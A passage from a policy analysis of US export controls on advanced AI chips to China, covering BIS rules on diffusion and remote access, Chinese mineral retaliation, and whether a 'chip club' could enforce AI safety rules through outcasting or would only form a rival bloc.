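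On the same day, BIS linked trade to inspections in a limited way. If a government persistently prevented American officials from checking how buyers used controlled goods, BIS could put companies there on its Entity List. Listed companies need a licence to receive controlled American goods, and BIS usually refuses it. The Chinese government could spare its companies this penalty by allowing the checks, but that would not gain it access to the best chips.

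The 2022 rules covered only chips that combined fast calculation with fast connections to other chips. A designer could therefore keep selling a powerful chip in China by slowing its connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, which is a chip's computing power relative to its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from ordering through companies elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

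In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy AI chips without limit. BIS would normally refuse licences for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Each remaining country had a default cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).

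TPP, BIS's measure of computing power, is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. An H100 performs just under 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. The cap was therefore about 50,000 H100s per country.

These groups resembled a club's membership list, with some benefits for good conduct. A country in the middle group could as much as double its cap by giving the US government satisfactory security commitments. A company could get a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). But a place in the top group depended on shared foreign policy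 interests as well as measures against diversion, and China had no way to leave the bottom group.

The list also divided the European Union, placing only ten of its 27 members in the top group even though goods move freely among all of them. The Kimberley Process avoids this problem by treating the European Union as one participant.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Chip companies and some partner governments had protested against the rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Because the rule was not enforced, nobody knows whether countries in the middle group would have accepted their caps or looked for chips elsewhere.

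### The rule on rented chips

After 2023, Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold compute to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this trade and the rule BIS wrote to restrict it. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule would prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls.

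Under the main provision, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of TPP to companies headquartered in China or another listed country, such as Russia or Iran. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, exceed the threshold.

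This provision applies in every foreign country, including close US allies. It does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent a large amount of compute in Virginia without breaching this rule.

The threshold still allows substantial training runs. A company with 758 H100s would need only about fifteen days to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose for training runs. Frontier models need much more computation, so the rule would do more to slow the leading Chinese developers than to stop smaller ones.

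A Chinese company might also try to stay below the threshold by spreading its rentals across many sites. If it rented 750 H100s in each of 100 separate data centres, it would have 75,000, less than 5% of China's estimated outside supply in 2026. It would struggle to use them all for one training run, because the rule adds together the compute in "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule does not make clear whether a data centre must also add together the compute of unrelated Chinese customers.

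The licence requirement still applies after a chip is delivered, a rule with no equivalent in the Kimberley Process. Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the data centre needs a licence. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

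Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough. The requirement covers any data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to these customers. The rule does not define that term, but lawyers expect the 12-million threshold to apply.

An operator that carries on without a licence faces "future export restrictions". It would keep its existing chips, so the penalty would matter only if it wanted to buy more. Most operators probably will want to, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. But an operator with mainly Chinese customers could buy from Huawei instead, if Huawei had chips to spare.

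BIS claims some of these services were already illegal. Since 2023 companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says this requirement always covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half of the compute, and it wants companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. BIS had said in earlier guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the new claims about past services contestable.

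The legal basis for the rest of the rule is uncertain too. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose the whole rule without it. Members of a chip club would be safer if each passed a law on remote access before the club relied on the ban.

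### Companies as inspectors

BIS leaves much of the checking to companies. A seller has to find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether it looks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership, and be able to show BIS the answer. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before delivery. A data centre that keeps its customers secret may therefore be unable to find a supplier.

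The checks extend to the customer's customers. A Singaporean company might rent chips to train a model for a company in Beijing, or might provide its own model to that company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say both cases can count as providing compute for a Chinese company. They expect data centres may have to rewrite contracts to get the information they need.

A club could copy this system cheaply, since companies would do most of the work and could lose their supply of chips if they refused. But the seller checks a file from a customer it wants to keep. Without an inspection, a false list of data centre customers could be as hard to challenge as the Republic of Congo's certificates were for Swiss officials.

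The checks also focus mainly on who is renting the chips, whereas a club with safety rules would need to know what the chips were doing. BIS faces this problem only for its one exception, which lets a data centre provide unlimited compute to Chinese companies for "commercial recommender systems". These only rank or suggest products and content, as an online shop does. The exporter has to report the arrangement, and any system that generates text, images or software is excluded. Since the same chips could run either kind of system, BIS would have to trust the report or find a way to verify the work.

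### Five countries with new licences

The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries and can add others to the list. It decides each application individually. National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement.

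A government can improve its companies' chances of getting American chips by cooperating with the United States, much as it could in a club. But the United States has not promised chips to every country that meets a fixed standard. A Thai company could lose its licence because American policy changed, even if the Thai government had done everything asked of it.

Companies headquartered in the United States and subsidiaries of American parents are exempt if their suppliers report their deliveries to BIS each month. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. BIS can probably supervise American companies more easily, but the five governments could reasonably suspect that the exemption is also meant to help those companies win business.

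The United Arab Emirates got better terms. Exports to it need licences, but BIS normally approves them. Transactions that involve only certain preapproved companies don't need a licence. The table compares these arrangements with the Diffusion Rule, using A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) for the current licensing policy. The separate rule on data centres with Chinese customers applies to every row.

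| Destination | Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan | No limit | No licence needed for the destination |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence, with a cap for each country | Licence decided case by case, unless the recipient is American |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence, with a cap | Licence normally approved, some companies exempt |
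| China | Normally refused | Normally refused, but case by case for some weaker chips |

The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could respond by restricting imports from them or putting companies on the Entity List, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In the stronger plan by Trager and colleagues, a state that kept trading with outsiders would lose its certificate under rules it had accepted. Under the US approach, the US would judge whether another country had done enough to stop evasion, and might restrict imports that had nothing to do with AI.

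It is too early to know how the five governments will treat the rule in practice. Malaysia was already moving towards closer supervision. The week before the rule appeared, its trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Officials could use those figures to spot a data centre that reported importing far more chips than its power use would support, which might mean that some had left the country.

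All five have reason to comply, because their data centres need American chips and could lose access to them. But they also have reason not to investigate too thoroughly, because Chinese customers pay for some of those data centres and any violations found might lead BIS to refuse more licences. A club would have the same problem unless it rewarded governments for reporting violations or sent its own inspectors.

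### Why the other suppliers comply

American law applies to Taiwanese and South Korean factories through the foreign direct product rule. The rule requires a company to get a US licence to ship an advanced chip made abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. Advanced factories everywhere depend on some of these. When BIS rescinded the Diffusion Rule, it kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

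The governments of Taiwan and South Korea therefore do not have to agree to each control. US controls, for example, ended China's legal purchases of high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reported that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the November rule. The Pakistani outlet named no companies, so this is weak evidence of how extensive the suspensions were.

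The November rule also restricts whose designs these factories may make. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips might design its own and have TSMC manufacture them. Factories and packaging companies now need a licence to ship many advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Designers based in Taiwan and certain allied countries can qualify, but according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli designers cannot and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. A rule aimed at China can therefore disrupt Taiwan's business with a country friendly to the United States.

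Governments have more control over chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own restrictions in 2023, and BIS apparently tried to match them when it revised the American rules that October. If only one country bans a type of machine, a competitor elsewhere may sell it to China instead, and the company that obeyed the ban loses the sale.

Such agreement is hardest to reach over machines that nobody has restricted yet. For example, the Dutch company Besi sells chip-stacking equipment to China, and a Dutch export ban could put almost half its sales at risk. An American official can regard the ban as a small addition to existing controls, but a Dutch minister might see it as a threat to a successful company. Club members might have to share such losses.

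Taiwan's interests are closer to American ones, because its government regards China as a military threat. Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its export control list in June 2025. But TSMC and its suppliers benefit from selling to as many customers as possible, and Taiwan has no vote on the American rules that determine whom they can sell to.

So far the four suppliers have cooperated well enough to keep China short of advanced chips, but that does not show that they would do so in a club. A government that tolerates American rules because its companies have no alternative might vote against the same rules in a club. But the United States could discourage members from leaving by keeping the foreign direct product rule in reserve. This threat would weaken if Asian and European companies replaced American parts and software, and each new American rule gives them another reason to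 try.

American policy has also been less steady than a club's rules might be. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to unlisted companies at least half owned by companies on the Entity List and certain other lists, then suspended the change six weeks later. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales of the H200. Ten months later it restricted remote access, under a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed. The law firm WilmerHale sees the unusual statement that they did so as a sign of disagreement within the government.

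Days after the rule took effect, President Trump helped Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, return as Nvidia's chief executive. A company in Seoul deciding whether to give up its Chinese customers has to guess which policy will last. If several governments had to agree to every change, the rules would be more predictable, but closing a loophole could take years.

### China's retaliation through minerals

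China produces much of the world's supply of several minerals that chip and weapons makers need. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony. China was also the leading producer of germanium.

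In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the United States, and tightened its checks on graphite exports. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reported that the ban caused shortages in the United States and that some companies redirected shipments through third countries. The United States has the same problem with its chip controls.

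In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China imposed export controls on seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic products. On 9 October, nine days after BIS published its rule on companies owned by listed companies, China announced broader controls. These would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad with American technology.

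At the end of that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea. On 7 November China suspended the October controls, and two days later it suspended the minerals ban until 27 November 2026 (The Business Times, *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US*, 2025). BIS suspended its ownership rule for a year from 10 November (Federal Register, 2025).

The Straits Times concluded that China's mineral controls had helped make Washington back down. The truce also covered tariffs, so it is hard to say how much of the American retreat concerned technology. The main controls on AI chips stayed in place. China seems to have been able to delay an extension of American controls but not to end the existing ones.

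Exporters of these minerals to the United States still need Chinese licences, so Chinese officials could reduce supplies by approving fewer licences, without announcing a new ban. A separate ban on supplying American military users also remained in force during the suspension.

After BIS issued the remote access rule, the Chinese Commerce Ministry said on 17 November 2026 that China would take countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and complained that it interfered in China's trade with other countries (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The rule took effect two days later.

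On 24 November, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban until 27 January 2027. It had already extended the pause in its October 2025 rare-earth controls until 10 January, when the trade truce is also due to expire. Reports up to the end of November describe threats against the remote access rule but no countermeasure.

The Chinese government may have decided that the truce mattered more than retaliating immediately, or it may be waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research organisation, stressed that the extension was for only two months and left China's other export controls in place. On 25 November the United States also announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. If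 China restricts minerals in January, it may be hard to tell whether it is responding to the tariff or to the chip rule.

### What an outsider can cost the members

The earlier model counted only what exclusion would cost the outsider. Members also have to decide whether to keep the ban going. Let B be what they gain by withholding chips, L the profits their companies lose, and R the harm the outsider does in return. The ban is worth keeping if

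B > L + R

R was close to zero for the Republic of Congo's trading partners because the country had little to withhold except diamonds that buyers could replace. Russia could have done more harm, but mostly to the diamond trade. China can respond to a chip ban by withholding gallium, which members also need for other purposes.

Suppose the ban is worth 30 to the members and costs their companies 10. The members gain 20 by keeping it. If the outsider then withholds a mineral and does 25 worth of harm, the members lose 5 and would be better off lifting the ban. But if other mines and refineries start operating and reduce the harm to 15, the members gain 5 by keeping the ban.

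An outsider's threat to withhold supplies is therefore strongest before members find other suppliers, just as a chip ban is strongest before the outsider builds its own factories. China's large share of low-purity gallium suggests that its gallium would take longer to replace than its antimony, since most antimony already comes from other countries. China would also lose sales by withholding minerals, and each interruption would give buyers a stronger reason to pay for alternatives. In November 2026 Trump promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce reliance on any single supplier of critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

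An outsider can also retaliate against a single member. Members might share the gain from withholding chips, but China's minerals ban applied only to the United States. A smaller member might find such a ban harder to withstand and could leave the club, even if the members as a group were better off continuing to withhold chips. BOL News reported that China was restricting rare-earth exports to Japan and that it was unclear whether Japan would get the same relief as the United States.

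Members could protect one another by sharing stockpiles or reselling minerals to the member under pressure. The outsider could then threaten to cut off anyone who resold them, as the United States threatens countries that let chips through to China. Members might also offer to relax the ban if they valued their supply of minerals more. The two sides will soon have a chance to make such a bargain, because China must decide by 27 January whether to extend its suspension again. Foreign data centres will need their American licences three weeks later.

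## Enforcing a rule or forming a bloc

China has called the American remote access rule "economic coercion," and any chip club would face the same charge. Its members could say they were enforcing a safety rule, and China could reply that they had formed a bloc to keep technology from a rival. Either kind of club might withhold the same goods. But the Chinese government would have a reason to change what it does only if the club were enforcing a rule, because then complying would get it the chips.

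### How exclusion can enforce law

The legal theory of outcasting comes from Hathaway and Shapiro's *Outcasting* (2011), which responds to critics who say that international law is not real law because no world police force makes states obey it. They argue that law has often worked without police. Medieval Iceland had no king to enforce its laws, so ordinary Icelanders enforced them, mainly by refusing to cooperate with outlaws.

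In their account, enforcement is a chain of rules. A driver who doesn't pay for parking gets a fine. If he ignores the fine, the law may require his employer to withhold part of his wages, and if the employer refuses, officials may eventually use force. In international law, the chain usually ends with other states refusing to cooperate with the violator.

Sometimes an organisation enforces its rules itself. The World Health Organization's assembly can suspend the vote of a member that does not pay its dues. More often, the organisation leaves enforcement to its members. Under the postal convention of 1947, if a country obstructed mail passing through it, other countries' postal services could stop exchanging mail with it. A chip club would probably work the same way. A central body might declare a breach, but licensing offices in Taipei or The Hague would have to stop the shipments.

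Hathaway and Shapiro also explain why some treaties require members to exclude an offender while others only permit it. When exclusion is costly to the members, a treaty can make it compulsory. For example, the UN Security Council required every UN member to apply sanctions to Libya, which was suspected of a role in the bombing of two airliners, and Libya eventually handed over the suspects. When members are too eager to exclude someone, perhaps because their own industries would gain, the treaty can require an impartial ruling first. A chip club would have both problems, because governments whose companies sell to China would be tempted to overlook violations, while a government that wanted to hold China back would be tempted to exclude it without sufficient grounds.

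### What outcasting cannot do

Outcasting works only if the members have something to withdraw. In 2011 Hathaway and Shapiro cited Burma as a country already so isolated that other states had few benefits left to deny it. China trades with almost every country, but it has reduced the club's power over it in one market by limiting its own H200 imports.

Powerful states are also harder to exclude, because the other members lose more by excluding them. Hathaway and Shapiro describe a case that Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state, won against American restrictions on online gambling. The World Trade Organization allowed Antigua to suspend intellectual property obligations worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua had not used this right when they wrote, partly because the sum was much smaller than it had requested. It also bought 58% of its imports from the United States and had far more to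 lose from a dispute than the United States did.

The last limit is that outcasting is non-violent. States can refuse to sell to an outcast whatever it does, but they may need force to stop it from acting on its own. Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of a port that forbids an unsafe oil tanker to sail. If the crew leaves anyway, only force will stop the ship.

A ban on chip sales does not require force against China, but a ban on Chinese chip factories probably would. Scher and colleagues count the freedom to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. A state that joins for this reason is avoiding a threat rather than gaining a benefit of cooperation.

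### A state that never accepted the rule

Hathaway and Shapiro define outcasting as denying benefits to "the disobedient". The Republic of Congo fits this definition because it joined the Kimberley Process and then broke its rules. China could not break the rules of a chip treaty it never joined. The Security Council can bind states without their consent, but China has a veto there.

Hathaway and Shapiro do discuss outsiders in their account of the Montreal Protocol. The protocol's ban on trade with non-parties encouraged states to join. It also made trade a privilege of membership, which the parties could suspend if a member broke the rules. Hathaway and Shapiro call states that stay out of treaties to protect their sovereignty "voluntary outcasts", which lose only the benefits that the treaty created.

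That description fits China less well. A state is a voluntary outcast only if it could have joined. Chinese companies were also buying advanced American chips for years before the 2022 controls, so a club would exclude them from a market it did not create. The trade in CFCs was older than the Montreal Protocol too, but the parties to that treaty were giving up CFCs, while members of most of the proposed chip clubs would keep buying chips.

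The same measure can enforce a rule against one party and only deny something to another. Suppose a Malaysian data centre keeps renting chips to a Chinese company without the licence that the November 2026 rule requires, and BIS then stops the data centre from buying more. The data centre is an outcast under American law because it broke a rule that applied to it. The Chinese company loses its chips too, although it may have done nothing wrong.

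### Five tests

Hathaway and Shapiro do not say how to tell a club that enforces a rule from a bloc, but their theory suggests much of what to look for.

Members should state the rule in advance and base it on conduct that a government can change, such as carrying out a banned training run, rather than on nationality. If they write the rule after deciding whom to exclude, the target has no chance to comply.

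The rule should also bind the members equally. A club that capped Chinese training runs but not American ones would be protecting the American lead, even if the cap was sensible. Members that must obey the rule also have a reason to make it no stricter than safety requires.

Someone other than the target's rival should decide whether the target has broken the rule. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that a charge is less likely to be a pretext if a disinterested party judges it, and that the target is then less likely to retaliate. This is difficult with AI, because the United States may know more than any other member about Chinese data centres and has the most to gain from finding a breach.

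The club should lift the penalty when the conduct changes. If it would still refuse to sell to China after China complied, China would have no reason to accept even a very small burden to comply.

Finally, the target should have accepted the rule or had a fair chance to join. A fair chance means it could enter on the same terms as the other members and no single rival could block its entry.

Two of these tests matter most, because exclusion cannot give a state any reason to comply if the rule does not concern conduct or the penalty never ends. The other three are mainly about fairness, and a state may obey an unfair rule if the penalty for disobeying is severe enough.

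### Applying the tests

One Cold War precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in 1950. The United States and its allies used it to agree which weapons, nuclear goods and industrial technology to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom set no standard of conduct that the Soviet Union could meet to have the controls lifted. In the 1980s the members relaxed their controls on China much further than those on the Soviet Union, largely because they saw China as a counterweight to Moscow.

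The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a separate body of exporting countries that agree on conditions for nuclear sales. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to supply any state other than those five unless IAEA inspectors can check all its nuclear facilities.

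The table shows how the tests apply to these two regimes, to the expulsion of the Republic of Congo, to the American rule as it affects Chinese companies, and to the three most detailed proposals.

| Case | Conduct, stated in advance | Binds members equally | Judge is not a rival | Ends when conduct changes | Accepted, or fair chance to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberley and the Republic of Congo | Yes: the duty to control exports was in the written rules | Yes, on paper | Yes: a South African-led team investigated and a Canadian chair acted | Yes: it returned after reforms | Yes: it joined in 2003 |
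| Non-Proliferation Treaty and Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes: suppliers publish their conditions | No: five states may keep nuclear weapons | Partly: the IAEA judges breaches, but its board is made up of states | Mostly: South Africa gave up its weapons and later joined the suppliers | Mostly: almost every state joined, but India could do so only by disarming |
| CoCom | No: controls depended on a country's bloc | No: members could buy what they denied to others | No: the target's rivals decided | No: controls on China eased with its alignment | No: the Soviet Union had no way in |
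| US rule of November 2026 | No: it applies because of where a customer has its headquarters | No: compute in American data centres is exempt | No: BIS decides | No: good conduct does not lift the restriction | No: China has nothing to join |
| Trager and colleagues | Yes: common standards for civilian AI | Yes, except that military AI is exempt | Yes: an international body certifies states | Partly: a certificate opens markets but may not bring chips | Probably: the club is meant to expand |
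| Belfield | Yes: an agency sets safeguards | Partly: an allied project might get the newest chips first | Doubtful: the agency would probably consist of US allies | Partly: assurances could restore access, but the last phase requires participation | Doubtful: he expects China to be outside |
| Scher and colleagues | Yes: numerical limits on training | Mostly: the limits apply to all, but the founders have vetoes | No: the United States and China would judge each other | Yes for an outsider, which could join | Yes: China would be a founder |

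The American rule publishes an exact threshold, but it still fails on conduct because the threshold matters only if the customer is from a restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists these countries, which include Cuba, Haiti and the Central African Republic. All except Macau are listed because they are under a US arms embargo, which is unrelated to how safely their companies train AI. BIS will review licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so a data centre might still get permission to serve a Chinese customer. That decision would apply to one transaction, and there is no standard the customer could meet to gain regular access.

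The proposals are strongest on conduct, because all three start from safety rules, and weaker on who judges a breach. Trager and colleagues want their organisation's board to include states with and without leading AI companies, along with technical experts and civil society, partly so that nobody can use the organisation for political ends outside its mandate. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres itself, which would give it more evidence but make its membership more important. Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept a finding from inspectors who all came from American allies.

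The security exception in international trade law affects whether members may legally refuse to sell chips to China, but it does not settle whether they are enforcing a rule or forming a bloc.

### How the nuclear suppliers made terms with India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has already dealt with an outsider that built its own capability. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries formed the group in response. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested weapons again in 1998.

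Exclusion hurt India's nuclear programme but did not stop it. By 2007 India's nuclear power stations were running well below capacity for lack of uranium, but the country had learned to build its own reactors and had a growing arsenal. The suppliers could keep refusing to trade with a country that was not going to disarm, or they could trade in return for something less than disarmament.

In 2005, the United States proposed reopening civilian nuclear trade with India. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and to place 14 of its 22 reactors, including some still under construction, under IAEA inspection by 2014. Earlier agreements already covered six of the 14, so the offer added eight. The eight reactors left out of the offer and the weapons programme stayed closed to inspectors. India also promised to follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules and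 to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing.

The group had 45 members and decided by consensus. Some, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, wanted stricter terms, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested another weapon. They gave way after American pressure and a public statement by India's foreign minister repeating the promise on testing. On 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement to open all its facilities.

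Supporters could say partial inspection was better than none and that India had accepted real obligations. Critics answered that imported fuel for the inspected reactors would free India's own uranium for weapons. The exception for India was also unfair to states that had given up the option of nuclear weapons in return for civilian trade, since India now had both the weapons and the trade. Pakistan wanted similar treatment but did not get it.

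A chip club could offer China a similar bargain, in which China could buy chips for civilian data centres that it opened to inspectors, while keeping its military ones closed. The critics' point about uranium would apply too, because every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company bought for an inspected data centre could free Huawei chips for one that inspectors never saw. Members might still accept this if the alternative was no inspections.

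Negotiating with China would probably be harder, for two reasons. India badly wanted foreign uranium, while the Chinese government has restricted imports of foreign chips. The United States was also courting India partly as a counterweight to China, so India's exception was a reward for alignment as well as conduct. India applied to join the group in 2016, but China insisted that new members should have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India is still not a member. It can therefore trade under rules that it has no vote on, much as Taiwan does in the diamond scheme.

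### The Chinese objection

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes forming exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and using technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain. Someone with no sympathy for China could still accept the best version of this argument. If AI becomes as basic to an economy as electricity, the states that control chips can decide how far every other country develops and attach conditions that have nothing to do with safety.

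Chinese scholars found such conditions in a draft rule that the Trump administration withdrew in March 2026. According to press reports, a project with more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed the host government to give security assurances and the recipient to invest in American AI. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) concludes that Washington is making itself the gatekeeper of the world's AI infrastructure and making chips something it can trade for political and economic alignment.

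Countries other than China have a similar complaint. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), Shivam Kumar points out that a state the United States places in a lower tier has no international forum in which to contest the decision and no right to an explanation.

An unnamed White House official answered the first complaint by saying the draft did not reflect President Trump's position. That answers the complaint about the draft, but the practice it described already existed. While negotiating for chips, the United Arab Emirates removed or agreed to remove Huawei equipment and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects.

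Another reply is that China does the same thing. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* describes China's new export controls as a mirror image of the American ones, since they also check how buyers use the goods and apply outside China. This makes it harder for Beijing to claim that it objects on principle. This reply doesn't answer objections from Malaysia or Brazil, which have no such controls to retaliate with.

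The Chinese scholars also object to American officials entering foreign data centres and reading their operating logs, which they regard as a challenge to the host country's sovereignty. A club could meet part of this objection by using international inspectors, or by leaving inspections to each country's own regulator, as Trager and colleagues suggest. But certified compute requires someone to inspect the data centres, so a government that rejected all outside checking could not accept it, however fair the rules were.

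### The case for denying a rival

Defenders of the American controls do not need to show that China has broken an agreement. Governments have long refused to sell weapons to military rivals, and nobody expects them to wait for a treaty breach first. AI chips are hard to treat differently, because the same chip can do civilian or military work. Some defenders also believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If they are right, a government that waited for proof of danger would act too late.

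Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, replies that the harms of this policy are clearer than its benefits. He says that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 controls. He thinks they pushed China to build its own chipmaking tools and to control its mineral exports, which will limit what the United States can do to China for a decade. He also argues that there is no evidence of any military gaining a decisive new capability from generative AI, but this is a weak objection to a policy meant to prevent such a capability. The evidence of harm is better, and includes a 2024 New York Fed study that found significant costs for the American companies whose technology the controls were meant to protect.

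Triolo's account also shows why denial is hard to turn into a stable rule. In October 2022 BIS treated logic chips at 14 and 16 nanometres as advanced, although leading manufacturers were already making chips at 7 and 5. After BIS restricted Nvidia's first weaker chip for China in 2023, the company designed the H20, and in April 2025 the government required a licence for that too. This is reasonable for someone who wants to preserve a lead, since the limit has to change as the technology does, but it meant that the government moved the limit each time Nvidia complied.

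The military argument may well justify withholding chips from China. But it cannot also support the claim that exclusion will make China accept safety rules, because a government that wants to keep its rival weak has no reason to sell it chips once it complies. American officials would have to decide whether they cared more about keeping China weak or getting it to accept the rules.

### Conditions that China could meet

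A third view is that a bloc can become a rule-based club if its members publish conditions that China could meet. Allies could start the club among themselves and open it later. The United States made a comparable offer during the Cold War, when President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. The IAEA began work four years later with the Soviet Union as a member. O'Keefe modelled *Chips for Peace* on Eisenhower's speech, with the United States and its democratic allies in the lead. In a Lawfare interview, he described the proposal's three parts as safety regulation, shared benefits and non-proliferation.

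CoCom's history gives this view some support. The committee closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a broader group that includes Russia, replaced it in 1996. Völkerrechtsblog credits the new group with bringing in more states and publishing its control lists. But since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has effectively blocked the group from adding controls on advanced chips and other new technologies, and the United States has worked around the group with allies such as Japan and the Netherlands. China has never been a member, and publishing the lists made the controls easier to understand without giving it a way to join.

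Kumar argues that published criteria would still sort states into groups, and that the states with the most technology would have the most influence over which criteria counted as fair. But he prefers a flawed shared system to decisions by one government.

The United States already leads a coalition, Pax Silica, that could try to form a trading club for certified AI chips. The State Department organised it to secure the supply chains behind AI. Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to *A Peace Etched in Silicon* in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune. CEPA, a Washington think tank, finds that the coalition chooses partners more for political trust than for technical strength, and calls for a clear definition of who qualifies. CEPA also quotes Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, who complains that Washington asks its partners to coordinate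 export controls while it sells H200 chips to China for a fee. If the United States will not follow the coalition's rules, China has little reason to expect equal treatment.

Conditions that China could meet would have to be specific. Members might offer a stated number of chips to any country that registered its large data centres and admitted international inspectors for a year. The members themselves would have to accept the same inspections. Defenders of controls would object that the Chinese government could take the chips and then expel the inspectors. Members could limit that risk by starting with a few data centres and older chips, and selling newer chips only after the inspections had worked for some time. Belfield notes that the IAEA's safeguards also began narrowly, covering only research reactors and small power reactors, and became extensive later.

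## What exclusion would do to an AI race

Even if exclusion never persuaded the Chinese government to accept safety rules, it would affect how carefully both sides build AI. In an AI race, developers or states cut precautions because they fear coming second. Two companies that both want to be first may still spend a month testing each new model, but they are racing once one skips the testing because it expects the other to do the same.

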